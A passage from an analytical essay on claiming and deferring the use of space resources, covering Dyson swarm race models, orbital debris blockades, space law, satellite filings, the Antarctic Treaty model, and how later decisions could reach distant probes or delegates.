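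Stone replicated the model and varied its inputs. He tried asteroids instead of Mercury, put the swarm closer to the Sun, accounted for refining materials, and changed the time needed to build each collector. He concluded that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. When a reader asked where the range came from, he called it a subjective opinion and said he was still working on the model and hadn't published it.

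In Stone's account, the first mover's collecting area grows about 80-fold in the first four years after the feedback begins, and about 150-fold in five. Someone who starts four years late would need an initial investment 80 times as large to catch up immediately. If the first mover spent $500 million, the second would have to spend $40 billion. A large state could afford this, but Stone suspected that it couldn't build and launch so many collectors in time.

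Growth of 80-fold in four years means the area doubles about every seven and a half months. Going from 80-fold to 150-fold in the fifth year means doubling takes about 13 months. If growth keeps slowing, the ratio between the leader and a latecomer on the same path will gradually shrink, even while the absolute gap widens. In Stone's comparison, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years. That is still a large lead, especially in a war where both swarms orbit the same star and distance doesn't protect the weaker side.

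Stone understated the energy available when he wrote that 0.1 per cent of a swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, puts the Sun's output at 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity's energy use in 2019 at 18.5 trillion watts. A thousandth of the Sun's output is therefore about 21 billion times what people use, or about 7 billion times if the collectors are one-third efficient. Stone's figure would be right only if the collectors turned about 3 per cent of the sunlight into useful power. At one-third efficiency, collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun could supply all the energy people use if they covered an area about the size of Switzerland.

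The speed of capture is much less certain than the size of the resource. Smith, then an undergraduate at Edinburgh, imagined factories on Mars launching 5.5 billion satellites, and thought the satellites could match the world's energy use within 50 years of the start of construction. Stone expects a swarm to be capturing the Sun's full output, about 20 trillion times the world's energy use, in roughly the same time. His figure depends on machines that can mine, refine and build with almost no help, and nobody has such machines.

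Heat could also slow the race. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* assumes that half the energy used to lift the planet's material ends up as heat, which Mercury has to radiate away. If its surface can't get hotter than 2,000 kelvin, roughly where its rocks melt, disassembly takes over 800 years. Even at 4,000 kelvin, about the limit for any known solid, it takes around 50. Asteroids would avoid much of this problem because they are spread out, so they lose heat more easily. But the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, so the collectors would have to be much thinner.

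The first mover also might not be able to keep the sunlight. Stone noted that a latecomer can build closer to the Sun and shade the first swarm. Competitors might keep moving inward until their materials couldn't withstand the heat, and the best design might then beat the earliest one. To hold her share, Alice would have to control everything between her collectors and the Sun, not just her own asteroids.

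### Would anyone get a head start?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, questioned whether the race around the Sun would matter much. He guessed that industry on Earth could still grow so much that one power might gain a decisive lead before anyone needed to go into space. If so, the contest between Alice and Bob over the belt would be decided on Earth. Davidson acknowledged that he might be wrong, and Stone replied that growth on Earth would eventually reach a limit while growth in space continued.

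Another reader, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted that a year's lead would be decisive but thought nobody would get one for that very reason. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too. For such a power, waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century. He also thought the race could be much shorter than Stone expected. A colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month would match Mercury's mass in about four years, if heat didn't stop it.

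Stone answered that a weaker power might still get ahead by betting on space while its rivals concentrated on Earth. It might pass off its early work as asteroid mining, though he gave this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and then only briefly. A third reader found the secrecy implausible because the technology is so far from ready that developing it would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide.

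If Kokotajlo is right, Alice keeps her share of the solar system only by growing as fast as Bob, even though nobody surprises her. To grow, she has to turn asteroids into factories and collectors, but she hoped to leave those asteroids unspent until her citizens had decided how to use them. If growth is slower, or if the law fixes each side's share in advance, she can leave far more of them alone.

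### Closing the way out

A first mover could also protect its lead by stopping others from leaving Earth. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) examines one method, in which a power that already has a self-sustaining base beyond Earth might fill low orbits with debris to destroy its rivals' rockets on the way up.

In Moorhouse's simple model, a rocket collides with dangerous debris nσvT times on average, where n is the density of the debris, σ the rocket's cross-section, v its speed relative to the debris and T the time it spends among the debris. Its chance of getting through without a collision is e^(−nσvT). A rocket leaving Earth crosses the crowded orbits in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. Moorhouse estimated that today's debris would cause one fatal collision for every two million launches.

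He then considered Kessler syndrome, in which collisions create debris that causes further collisions. In a pessimistic case 500,000 times as dangerous as today, he calculated an average of 0.25 collisions per launch. About 78 per cent of rockets would survive, so each successful launch would cost about 28 per cent more. The debris would badly affect satellites, but spacecraft could still leave Earth.

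Moorhouse was somewhat more worried about debris released deliberately. In the worst case, where the debris is ground into millimetre-wide grains and every hit is fatal, a rocket could expect about 1.7 collisions for every 10,000 tonnes in orbit, so only 18 per cent of rockets would get through 10,000 tonnes. Nearly 15,000 tonnes of human-made objects are in orbit now, but mostly in much larger pieces. He thought about a million tonnes of debris, in the worst mix of sizes and heights, would make conventional launches unfeasible without better shielding or avoidance.

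Shielding could defeat much of this, however. Small grains also fall back to Earth fairly quickly, so the blockader would have to keep replacing them, and other countries would probably notice thousands of tonnes going up. In the discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse said that the threat had seemed potentially very important before he studied it but now seemed much less so, and that there might be much better ways to block launches without debris. A debris blockade is therefore unlikely, but Alice could still lose access to space if someone threatened to shoot her rockets down.

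### A reason to leave resources unused

Some physicists and philosophers have argued that a civilisation should hold resources for an extremely long time even if it already knows what it wants. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed this in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* as an explanation for why we see no aliens. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the dormancy of some animals in hot seasons, is that advanced civilisations exist but are mostly inactive until the universe gets colder.

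The argument starts from Landauer's principle, by which erasing a bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Empty space is now at about 2.7 kelvin, and over more than a trillion years it will cool towards roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. On this argument, a civilisation that saved its energy until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with it.

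If that were right, anyone who wants as much computing as possible would gain by waiting, and the fraction of a billionth lost each year would be trivial by comparison. But a civilisation that waited would still have to claim its resources before going dormant, and protect them from rivals and natural losses during that time.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the paper's physics in a 2019 comment. They argued that a computer can transfer its disorder to the vast amounts of matter in today's universe that are far from maximum disorder, instead of sending waste heat into empty space. Each bit it erases uses up one bit of order elsewhere, whatever the temperature of space, so a civilisation could do the same computing now as it could after waiting for space to cool.

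Their objection removes the 10³⁰-fold bonus for waiting but doesn't add a penalty. Alice can still leave the belt unused because she doesn't know what it is for. Even without that objection, the aestivation argument would be a poor basis for a value-neutral strategy, because people who want computation would get the bonus while those who want wilderness would gain nothing comparable.

### Which resources cannot wait

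The nearest resources face the most immediate pressure. More than 11,000 active satellites now orbit Earth, and those in low orbits cluster around 550 kilometres up. According to Forethought's note, Kessler syndrome is more likely than not within ten years of a very rapid expansion of automated industry if operators keep breaking disposal rules and nobody improves avoidance or cleanup. An orbit can therefore lose much of its value while people are still deciding how to use it, and no single claimant can keep it clear of debris.

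The law also makes it hard to hold orbits in reserve. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates radio frequencies and the orbits that go with them, and gives some priority to whoever files first. But a filing lapses if the operator doesn't start using the frequencies within seven years, so Alice can't reserve an orbit while people spend three centuries debating how to use it.

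A few ridges near the Moon's poles get sunlight for most of the year and lie close to dark craters that hold ice. Several countries want to land there, and the best sites are so small that an early base could crowd out a later one. Alice may have only years or decades to act, and if Bob melts the ice for rocket fuel, nobody can put it back.

The rest of the solar system is much larger, and how urgently Alice needs to claim it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Stone thought work on a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060. Until someone has machines that can build more of themselves from asteroids, Alice can lose a few convenient asteroids but hardly the whole belt. After that, she could lose most of it by waiting a few years, unless an agreement or her own industry holds Bob back. Alice should therefore pay more attention to Bob's industrial capacity than to forecast dates.

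Other stars come last in the contest for the long-term future. Stone put about 70 per cent of that contest on Earth, about 30 per cent around the Sun, and almost none in interstellar space. Whoever controls most of the Sun's energy could interfere with a rival's launches or use that energy to send out faster probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe, so a power with a swarm around the Sun could start very quickly.

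Christiano thought the main reason to hurry at that stage would be that nearby stars go to whoever reaches them first, and he expected people to have replaced that rule by then. If the rule still holds, Alice could lose the nearest stars by waiting a year, but otherwise she loses almost nothing by letting the debate go on.

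## How small a claim can be and still hold

If Alice has to claim part of the belt before her citizens know what they want from it, she would like the claim to be as small as possible. A small claim costs less and leaves more uses open, but it also has to keep Bob out, perhaps for centuries. A fleet of refineries might do that, but by building one Alice would more or less decide what the belt is for.

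### Five sizes of claim

The smallest claim Alice can make is a declaration that the asteroid belt is hers. Bob will respect it only if he expects her to act on it, or if he wants her to respect a declaration of his own. Withdrawing it requires no action in the belt, but her leaders may lose an election if they have told voters that the asteroids belong to them.

Alice could also register the claim on a public list that she and Bob both use. Bob then has a reason to respect her entry, because the same list protects his. They also have less to argue about, because the list shows who claimed first. Alice can undo the claim by cancelling her entry. But if Bob has no entries worth protecting, he can ignore the list.

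A marker or sensor on an asteroid commits Alice slightly more. A sensor can show that Bob has been there, which is useful if she can punish him in some other way, such as by cutting off trade. He may also have a legal duty not to disturb it. She can undo this claim by switching the device off or collecting it.

An occupied site has equipment too large to ignore, and perhaps people. Bob can't build on the same ground without removing what is there, which would amount to an attack. Undoing the claim means flying any people home, dismantling the base and dealing with its waste. The base will also suit the purpose Alice's engineers designed it for better than others.

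The largest claim is a working industry, with mines, power stations and factories that supply one another. It can repair itself and pay for its own defence, and Bob may hesitate to attack it if his own companies buy from it. To undo it, Alice has to close businesses that people depend on, and she can't put the ore back. A self-replicating probe sent to another star starts out as small as a sensor but has to become an industry to do its work.

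The worked example assumed that every claim holds until the debate ends. Suppose instead that a claim holds with probability h and costs c, and that Alice gets nothing if it fails. Claim-and-defer is then worth

h[92(1 − e) + Fe] − c,

where e is still the chance that the claim fixes the belt's use and F is what the belt is worth in that case. The table takes F as 30, and its other inputs are invented too.

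| Claim | Chance it holds (h) | Chance it fixes the use (e) | Cost (c) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 18.4 |
| Registration | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 35.8 |
| Sensor | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5 | 55.1 |
| Occupied site | 0.9 | 0.4 | 15 | 45.5 |
| Working industry | 0.95 | 0.9 | 30 | 4.4 |

On these numbers Alice should send sensors, because Bob would find a smaller claim too easy to ignore and a larger one would destroy much of the value it protects. But the answer depends on how others treat each kind of claim. If both powers honoured the register and an entry had a 95 per cent chance of holding, registration would be worth 86.4 and Alice wouldn't need to send anything. If sensors had only a 30 per cent chance of holding, they would be worth 20.7 and she would do better to build a base.

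### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

The Outer Space Treaty seems at first to rule out all five. Article II bars countries from appropriating any part of space "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. Alice's declaration therefore has no legal force, and her base and factories would not give her title to the ground beneath them. She can't easily avoid this by sending a company, because Article VI makes her responsible for what her companies do in space.

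However, other articles protect whatever Alice puts on the asteroid. Under Article VIII, as reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, a country keeps jurisdiction over the objects on its registry, and landing an object on a celestial body doesn't affect who owns it. Alice therefore still owns the sensor she placed on the asteroid, even though she can't own the asteroid itself.

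Article IX requires each country to act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the others. Suppose Alice has a seismometer on an asteroid and Bob plans to blast for ore nearby. If he has reason to believe the blasting would cause potentially harmful interference, the article requires him to consult her before he starts. If he doesn't, she can request a consultation. But neither of them has a veto, and the article sets no deadline for the talks and no procedure if they fail.

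Nobody can force Bob to comply either, because the treaty created no court or police force (Space Daily, *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967*, 2026). Alice can't make up for this by fortifying an asteroid, because Article IV forbids military bases and fortifications on celestial bodies. Article XVI also lets any country withdraw on one year's notice, so the treaty offers little security during a debate that may last three hundred years.

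In *Return to the Moon*, the lawyers Nelson and Schuman (2026) argued that the treaty forbids appropriation in law but permits something close to it in practice. It allows countries to build installations, which take up ground, and protects those installations from interference. The lawyers thought the treaty's articles could be reconciled only if occupying ground is not in itself appropriating it. It is unclear how long a country can stay before occupation becomes appropriation. There is very little practice to go on, though hardware from the Apollo missions has been on the Moon for more than fifty years.

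The Apollo hardware also shows that an abandoned object may protect very little. The United States still owns the landers, so nobody else may remove them. But owning a lander is different from controlling the plain around it, and it is hard to interfere with a machine that no longer does anything. For the law to keep Bob at a distance, Alice probably needs equipment that is still running.

### A wire on a sunlit ridge

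The peaks of eternal light, sunlit ridges near the Moon's poles, are a useful test of how small such equipment could be. Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016) argued in *The Peaks of Eternal Light* that a country could in effect take over one of these ridges with a single wire.

The Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees, so the highest ground near the poles can stay in sunlight almost all the time. Equipment there needs fewer heavy batteries and avoids most of the cold of the lunar night. These peaks cover only about one square kilometre altogether, while permanently shadowed craters, some of which may hold ice, cover thousands. At the south pole, each area that is lit more than 70 per cent of the time is only a few hundred square metres. Engineers can reduce the scarcity somewhat by building upwards. Ten metres above the surface, a region of 200 by 500 metres is lit more than 90 per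 cent of the time.

In the thought experiment, a small rover unrolls a bare wire at least 100 metres long along one of these ridges, and perhaps mounts it on posts. The wire is a radio telescope that continuously observes the Sun at wavelengths longer than 10 metres, which Earth's atmosphere mostly blocks. Elvis and his co-authors thought a country could install it within years rather than decades.

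Any electrical equipment nearby would interfere with the telescope, and a passing vehicle could disturb the posts. Article XII of the treaty opens every installation on the Moon to visitors from countries that offer the same access. But visitors have to give notice and take "maximum precautions" to avoid interfering with normal operations, and nobody could visit this telescope without interfering. Its owner can therefore keep others off the ridge without claiming it, just by asking them to meet their obligations, and can then trade access to the ridge for concessions elsewhere.

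A rival could object that Article I promises free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Elvis and colleagues thought the law did not settle how much protection an experiment is due, or for how long. Their argument holds only if precaution takes priority over access and the telescope does real science. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's whaling programme was not for scientific purposes, which they took as evidence that people can sometimes agree on when science is a pretext.

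They proposed that scientists judge lunar experiments by two standards. An experiment's effect on a site should be proportionate to its scientific aim, and whoever runs it should take reasonable steps to avoid excluding others. Applying these standards would rule out the worst abuses but probably not the wire, which is cheap, useful and hardly touches the ground. A critic might do better to ask why the wire has to be at the south pole, where other countries want to go, when the north pole has larger and better-lit ridges.

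The wire comes close to what Alice is looking for. It uses up nothing, and she can roll it up when the debate ends. She loses the solar power she could have collected in the meantime, but none of what will arrive later. Still, the wire is not neutral, because people who want to use the ridge's sunlight to mine ice in the craters below have to wait, while people who want to leave the ridge alone lose little.

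The claim also depends on the telescope working. If Alice switches it off, Bob has no normal operations to disturb. She can postpone deciding what the ridge is ultimately for, but she has to keep the observatory running until then.

### A reactor and a keep-out zone

The United States plans to put a much larger object, a nuclear reactor, near the south pole. On 31 July 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, ordered the agency to develop one that produces at least 100 kilowatts and have it ready for launch around the end of 2029. The directive, which NASA Watch reproduced, said China and Russia had announced a lunar reactor for the mid-2030s. It warned that whichever country got there first "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" and hinder American plans for a base.

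The legal argument is much the same as for the wire. The duty of due regard means others shouldn't interfere with sensitive infrastructure, and Scientific American explained how a country could rely on that duty to declare a zone around its reactor. Duffy went further days after signing the directive. Nelson and Schuman quote him as wanting to "get there first and claim that for America", meaning the part of the Moon with both ice and sunlight. They note that no formal policy document repeated the word "claim", but worry that such talk from a leading space power could push other countries towards territorial strategies too.

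The plan has since shrunk. According to *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*, an executive order of December 2025 called for a lunar reactor ready for launch by 2030, and in April 2026 the White House gave NASA 30 days to start a programme to build one. On 23 November 2026 NASA was still looking for companies to design it, according to Lam's (2026) *NASA Seeks Partners to Design First Nuclear Reactor for the Moon*. The reactor must now produce 20 kilowatts, enough for about 16 American homes, according to UA.News' *NASA announces tender for 20-kilowatt lunar reactor*, citing the energy site OilPrice. Proposals are due by 21 December, and the winners will have 18 months to build and test a non-nuclear prototype. Russia's space agency has told a contractor to build its lunar power plant by 2036.

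The United States may miss its date. It has spent more than $20 billion on space nuclear projects over the decades and flown only one reactor, in 1965. Nobody has built the new reactor yet, so the debate over its keep-out zone is still hypothetical.

UA.News reports that, under the tender, the reactor must add no more than 5 rem a year to an astronaut's radiation dose at a distance of one kilometre. If NASA kept everyone outside that distance, the resulting zone would cover about 3.1 square kilometres, or three times the estimated area of all the peaks of eternal light.

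The size of the zone would also depend on how well the reactor is shielded, so Alice would get a larger claim if she saved money on shielding. On the airless Moon, radiation straight from the reactor weakens with the square of the distance. A reactor that leaked four times as much would reach the same limit at two kilometres instead of one, and its zone would cover four times as much ground.

The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for exploring the Moon, provide for "safety zones" around lunar operations. International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* reported 76 signatories in October 2026. China and Russia haven't signed. The accords aren't binding, and *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* adds that they cover only governments' civil activities, not companies or national security. Under the accords, a safety zone should end when the operation inside it ends, so a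 signatory that wants to keep a zone has to keep operating there.

The reactor resembles claim-and-defer in one respect: its purpose is vague. Good Morning America noted that Duffy's directive did not specify exactly what the reactor would power. Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, said in April 2026 that nobody could be certain the Moon would need so much fission power, but that it was the perfect place to learn skills for Mars.

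A lunar power supply attracts other projects that need power. NASA has made eight companies eligible for a lunar delivery contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and is building a nuclear-powered rover to help choose sites for its base. A reactor that is running when those deliveries arrive will make it much cheaper to build in some places than in others. By then the United States may have turned an occupied site into a working industry without ever deciding how to use its part of the Moon.

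### Filing for orbits

Registration has been tested longest with satellite orbits. Countries that file late with the International Telecommunication Union generally have to coordinate with earlier filers to avoid interference. A filing protects a satellite's radio signals but does not grant ownership of its orbit. Filing costs far less than building a satellite, so countries have often filed for satellites they might never launch. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 positions above the equator. Other operators objected, and Tonga ended up with far fewer, some of which it leased out.

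The seven-year limit on unused filings was a weak test for constellations, because launching one satellite could secure the rights for thousands. In 2019 governments added deadlines for constellations in the main commercial frequency bands. An operator must launch 10 per cent of its satellites within nine years of filing, half within twelve, and all of them within fourteen. If it misses the first deadline, it keeps the right to ten times as many satellites as it has launched. If it misses the second, it keeps the right to twice as many, and if it misses the third, only to those already in orbit.

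In late December 2025, Chinese applicants filed for about 200,000 satellites, most of them in two constellations of 96,714 each. To meet the first deadline under these rules for both constellations, they would need about 19,300 satellites in orbit by the end of 2034, well over the roughly 14,000 active satellites in orbit at the start of 2026. If they had launched only 1,000 for each constellation by then, they would keep the right to 10,000 each. The applicants may therefore plan to launch all of these satellites, or they may be cheaply securing a place in the queue so they can decide later how many to launch.

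In January 2026 SpaceX asked America's Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. It also asked the commission to waive its own deadlines, which normally require an operator to launch half a constellation within six years and the rest within nine. If regulators grant such waivers, the largest operators could hold orbits in reserve while smaller ones still had to launch on time.

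In certain frequency bands, the union has instead set aside at least one position above the equator for every member country, whether or not it has a satellite. Poorer countries had worried that nothing would be left by the time they could afford to launch. So a registration can hold for decades without use, at least where the members have agreed on everyone's share beforehand.

### Paying for a claim by using it

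Proposals for mining in space include similar deadlines. In 2019, The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, which brought together people from governments, companies and universities, published its *Building Blocks* for a future agreement. Under the proposal, an operator could register a priority right to search for or extract resources at a site, and other countries would recognise that right for up to a maximum area and period. The group would also allow safety zones that didn't block others' free access to the area, though a country could restrict access for a limited time if it gave notice and reasons.

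Elvis and his co-authors also suggested licences for the peaks of eternal light that would expire or need renewing, so that nobody could hold a peak for ever. They considered compensating countries that a licence shuts out, including those that can't reach the Moon. Alice could accept paying compensation, but an expiry date could end her claim before the debate is over.

Many rules on Earth also require people to use what they claim in order to keep it. Under the American mining law of 1872, someone who staked a claim on public land had to do at least $100 worth of work on it each year, or anyone else could claim it. In much of the western United States, people who take water from a river must put it to "beneficial use" to keep their right to it. In California they can lose the right after five years of not using the water.

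These rules exist to stop hoarding. As an earlier section explained, a claim is an option, and buyers of financial options pay for them. If claims were free to make and keep, Alice and Bob would each claim everything they could reach, including things they did not seriously plan to use, and charge latecomers for access. Requiring use makes it expensive to hold more than one needs. It also lets someone else try if the first claimant does nothing.

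This is a serious problem for claim-and-defer, because Alice looks like a hoarder from the outside. She has taken a large resource, isn't using it, and can't say when she will start. She may honestly intend to let her citizens decide, but a speculator would say the same thing. A regulator who can't tell them apart will either take the belt from both or let both keep it.

If the rules require Alice to use the belt, they push her towards larger claims. In the table, she would have to replace sensors worth 55.1 with an industry worth 4.4. She might instead do the least that counts as use, but even that could be wasteful. Farmers sometimes put water on low-value crops because they would otherwise lose their right to it.

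The definition of use also favours some values over others. For a long time, western water law generally counted water as used only if someone took it out of the river, so a person who wanted to leave it there for the fish couldn't hold a right to it. Colorado changed this in 1973 by letting a state board hold rights to water that stays in the stream. A law that required Alice to "use" the belt would work against citizens who want to leave it alone, unless it counted preservation as a use.

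An annual fee would suit Alice better, because it discourages hoarding without forcing the holder to choose a use early. In the early 1990s Congress replaced the work requirement on most American mining claims with an annual fee, which is now about $200. A typical claim covers about 20 acres, so someone could hold a thousand of them, or about 80 square kilometres, for $200,000 a year without digging. The claims would still be valid only if the holder had found a valuable mineral.

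But a fee is neutral only between holders who can afford it. Alice has to earn the money for perhaps three hundred years, and if she earns it from the belt, she is using the belt. Someone also has to set and collect the fee. Nobody has that authority in space, and whoever got it would have a good deal of influence over who could afford to wait.

### Claims held in suspense

In Antarctica, countries have kept territorial claims for more than sixty years without having to use the land. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent by the 1950s, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own.

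The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left existing territorial claims unresolved. Under Article IV, a country that signs does not give up its own claims or accept anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does can support or weaken a claim. This removes both the reward for using land first and the penalty for not using it. Chile doesn't strengthen its claim by building another station, and Norway can leave most of its sector empty without losing its claim.

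But the treaty doesn't let the claimants keep each other out. Scientists from any member country can work in any sector, and members can inspect each other's stations. The claims still exist on paper, but they aren't claims in the sense that matters to Alice, because they don't give anyone the power to exclude others. The continent is preserved because everyone has accepted the same limits. The treaty bans military activity, and a protocol signed in 1991 bans mining. Antarctica is therefore closer to a pause than to claim-and-defer.

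Under the treaty, countries can still gain a say in what happens to Antarctica by being active there, though building on land doesn't give them a claim to it. A country that joined later gets a vote in the treaty's meetings only while it does substantial scientific research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. The arrangement also favours countries that claimed land early, since seven still have claims in reserve and no other country can add one. Latecomers might reasonably question the choice of 1959 as the cutoff.

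Alice and Bob could make a similar agreement about the belt. Both would keep the claims they had when they signed, and nothing they did afterwards would strengthen or weaken those claims. Alice could then leave her asteroids empty for three centuries without forfeiting them. But the countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 had little to gain from Antarctica's minerals, which were mostly under ice and far too expensive to reach. Alice and Bob would be giving up resources that each could start using the following year, and Alice turned to claim-and-defer because she couldn't count on Bob to wait.

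## How a later decision reaches a distant claim

Once Alice's citizens have decided what the asteroid belt is for, they still have to tell the machines that hold it. This is easy in the belt, since a radio message from Earth arrives in under an hour. But a message to a probe at another star takes years, and a message to some galaxies never arrives. If the decision can't reach a claim, whoever or whatever is there will decide instead.

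A reader raised this problem in a 2021 comment on Christiano's proposal to decouple deliberation from competition. If people compete as hard as they can, they will probably settle space as fast as possible, and some ships will end up permanently out of contact with each other. The reader suggested four ways around this. People could pause before settling space, finish bargaining before anyone leaves, give each ship whatever is needed to make the decision on board, or send the ships ahead and transmit instructions after deciding at home.

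Christiano replied that he was basically optimistic about all of them. He expected settlement to be extremely slow compared with deliberation because, with mature technology, minds might run a million times faster than biological humans. At that speed, Alice's three-hundred-year debate would take less than three hours. He thought deliberation might not finish until the end of the universe, but that it would soon get far enough for people to reach clear agreements about space, and probably a "grand compromise" that let them continue thinking separately.

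### Settling it before anyone leaves

During a pause no ships launch, so none need special equipment. But Alice has to trust that Bob isn't secretly preparing to launch, and the pause fails if he is. Christiano expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space, so he thought some agreement of this kind was realistic. He was much less sure that it would last long enough for biological humans to make use of it. In his original proposal, he had imagined ten years or more of deliberation, perhaps a generation, and he conceded that even this might not be realistic.

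The reader had objected that a debate among biological humans might be so slow that the fastest ships could leave before it ended. Christiano agreed that such a debate would have to happen late. His best guess was that many people would stay on Earth and take years or decades to decide about their own share, after much faster negotiations had ensured that they wouldn't lose most of it by being slow. But he didn't think even that was very likely. A pause could therefore be long enough for Alice's and Bob's AI systems to strike a deal, but much too short for their citizens to work out what they want.

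The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt would end the pause when a condition is met instead of on a set date. His book *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) argues that people should not begin effectively irreversible settlement until someone has demonstrated robust constraints that would limit suffering. His examples of irreversible steps include seeding distant planets with microbes, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and launching self-replicating probes. Under this rule, Alice could not launch her probes, even if their only instruction was to wait. The pause would never end if nobody found a convincing way to demonstrate the constraints.

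If Alice and Bob finish bargaining before the ships leave, each ship carries the terms of their agreement. They have to trust each other to keep to it and trust that they foresaw everything important. Christiano found it hard to see how people could understand the situation well enough to write down an acceptable division of the universe directly. He thought they would do better to agree on a process for deciding, flexible enough to handle surprises. But if that process is still running when the ships leave, the ships need a way to receive its result.

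The bargain also depends on when Alice and Bob make it. They might agree to treat each other well while neither knows who will end up stronger. But if they negotiate slowly while the competition speeds up, one of them may be far ahead before they agree, and will then have little reason to be generous. Christiano suggested a minimal agreement they could reach quickly. Long after the competition, they would divide the resources according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing the result. He called such ideas pretty weird and said he had no real story about how to cope with the problem.

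### Sending someone along to decide

Alice could instead send the decision-makers with the ships. The reader described three versions of this, each more ambitious than the last.

In the simplest arrangement, every ship carries copies of a few leaders or owners. The copies are either uploads (minds copied from brains onto computers) or computer models that predict what those people would choose. Alice has to trust that the copies are accurate and will choose well in isolation. A leader who listens to critics at home might become quite strange after a thousand years with only a few colleagues. Copies on different ships may also reach different conclusions, in which case Alice's citizens would not have made one shared decision about their galaxies.

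A ship could also carry everyone the leaders might want to consult, but one difficulty is weight. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, notes that estimates of the information in a human brain often come to hundreds of terabytes, give or take a factor of ten, while DNA storage can already hold hundreds of petabytes per gram. A gram could therefore store the data for roughly a thousand people. The 30-gram payload that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed for their probes could hold about 30,000 people if it carried nothing else, but the data for eight billion would weigh about eight tonnes. An antimatter probe with the same proportions as theirs, which weighs 5 kilograms at launch, would then weigh over 1,300 tonnes. A few leaders would add only milligrams, so weight alone could push a power in a hurry towards leaving most people out.

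In the most ambitious version, the copies work out what bargain people would have struck on Earth, and each ship carries it out on its own. Ships that run the same program on the same inputs will get the same answer, however far apart they are. The reader thought this might happen by default through acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Alternatively, a large coalition could commit to following a process that it had no time to run on Earth.

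Everyone then has to trust the program and its models of the people involved, because any mistake will be repeated at every claim. The ships also have to leave what they discover on the way out of the program's inputs, or treat it separately, since different inputs could produce different bargains. If Alice can run the program before she signs up to it, she can see the result and might accept only programs that favour her. The promise to follow the process is most credible when nobody can run it yet, which is also when people know least about whether it works.

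Christiano thought it would be very easy for people to buy part of every ship, or otherwise make sure a delegate they trusted was on board. The delegate could be a copy of whichever enhanced mind they would have used to deliberate at home. Some delegates would share control of the ship, while others would only inform whoever controlled it. He expected the technology for this to arrive well before ships that travel at the highest possible speed.

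A delegate also has to stay the same for a very long time. *AGI and lock in* argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, would make this feasible. Such AI could preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, and institutions built from it could competently pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Alice could therefore keep her decision open, because her delegates would remain faithful to her all the way to another galaxy. Bob could use the same technology to close a decision permanently, by sending out delegates that will never reconsider a bad idea.

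Lukas Finnveden has since argued that interstellar settlement is so slow and difficult that people will probably develop very capable AI first, leaving plenty of time to find solutions, such as AI monitors that travel with the settlers. But that depends on people first learning how to make AI systems do what they intend.

### Sending the answer afterwards

The last option, sending the ships ahead and the instructions later, is closest to what claim-and-defer promises.

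The reader suggested protecting the instructions with cryptography. Before launch, Alice creates two linked keys. She keeps the private key at home and puts the public key on every probe. Once her citizens have decided, she signs their instructions with the private key. Each probe uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message, and ignores any message that fails. Bob can read the public key, but he can't forge a signature unless he can break the mathematics behind it.

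Bob might break the code within three centuries. Alice can send the probes a better code, but she has to sign that message with the old key, so she must send it before Bob breaks the old code. If Bob breaks it at an outpost closer to a probe than Earth is, his forgery could arrive before her message.

Each probe also needs a rule for what to do if no valid instruction comes. It could wait forever, which wastes the claim if home has been destroyed. Or it could start building habitats after ten thousand years, but then citizens who want habitats can get their way by prolonging the debate until the deadline. The same problem arises if Alice splits the private key among seven people and requires five of them to sign. A thief then has to corrupt five people, but any three can block the decision by refusing to sign, which triggers the default.

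Christiano named a different weakness as the main obstacle. If Alice's descendants at home are compromised, her descendants abroad are vulnerable too, because they obey whatever instructions come from home. The people at home could also go badly wrong without anyone attacking them. He found compromise more worrying because it can happen either at home or abroad. A signature proves only that the sender had the key. The sender may have stolen it, or someone may have manipulated the citizens into their conclusion.

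Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that someone takes over at home before the decision, and a separate 5 per cent chance that someone takes over any given probe. A probe with its own faithful delegate fails 5 per cent of the time. One that waits for instructions fails if someone takes over either home or the probe, which happens 14.5 per cent of the time. Failures at home also affect every claim at once, whereas delegates on separate ships might fail separately. However, instructions can include everything people at home have learned since the launch.

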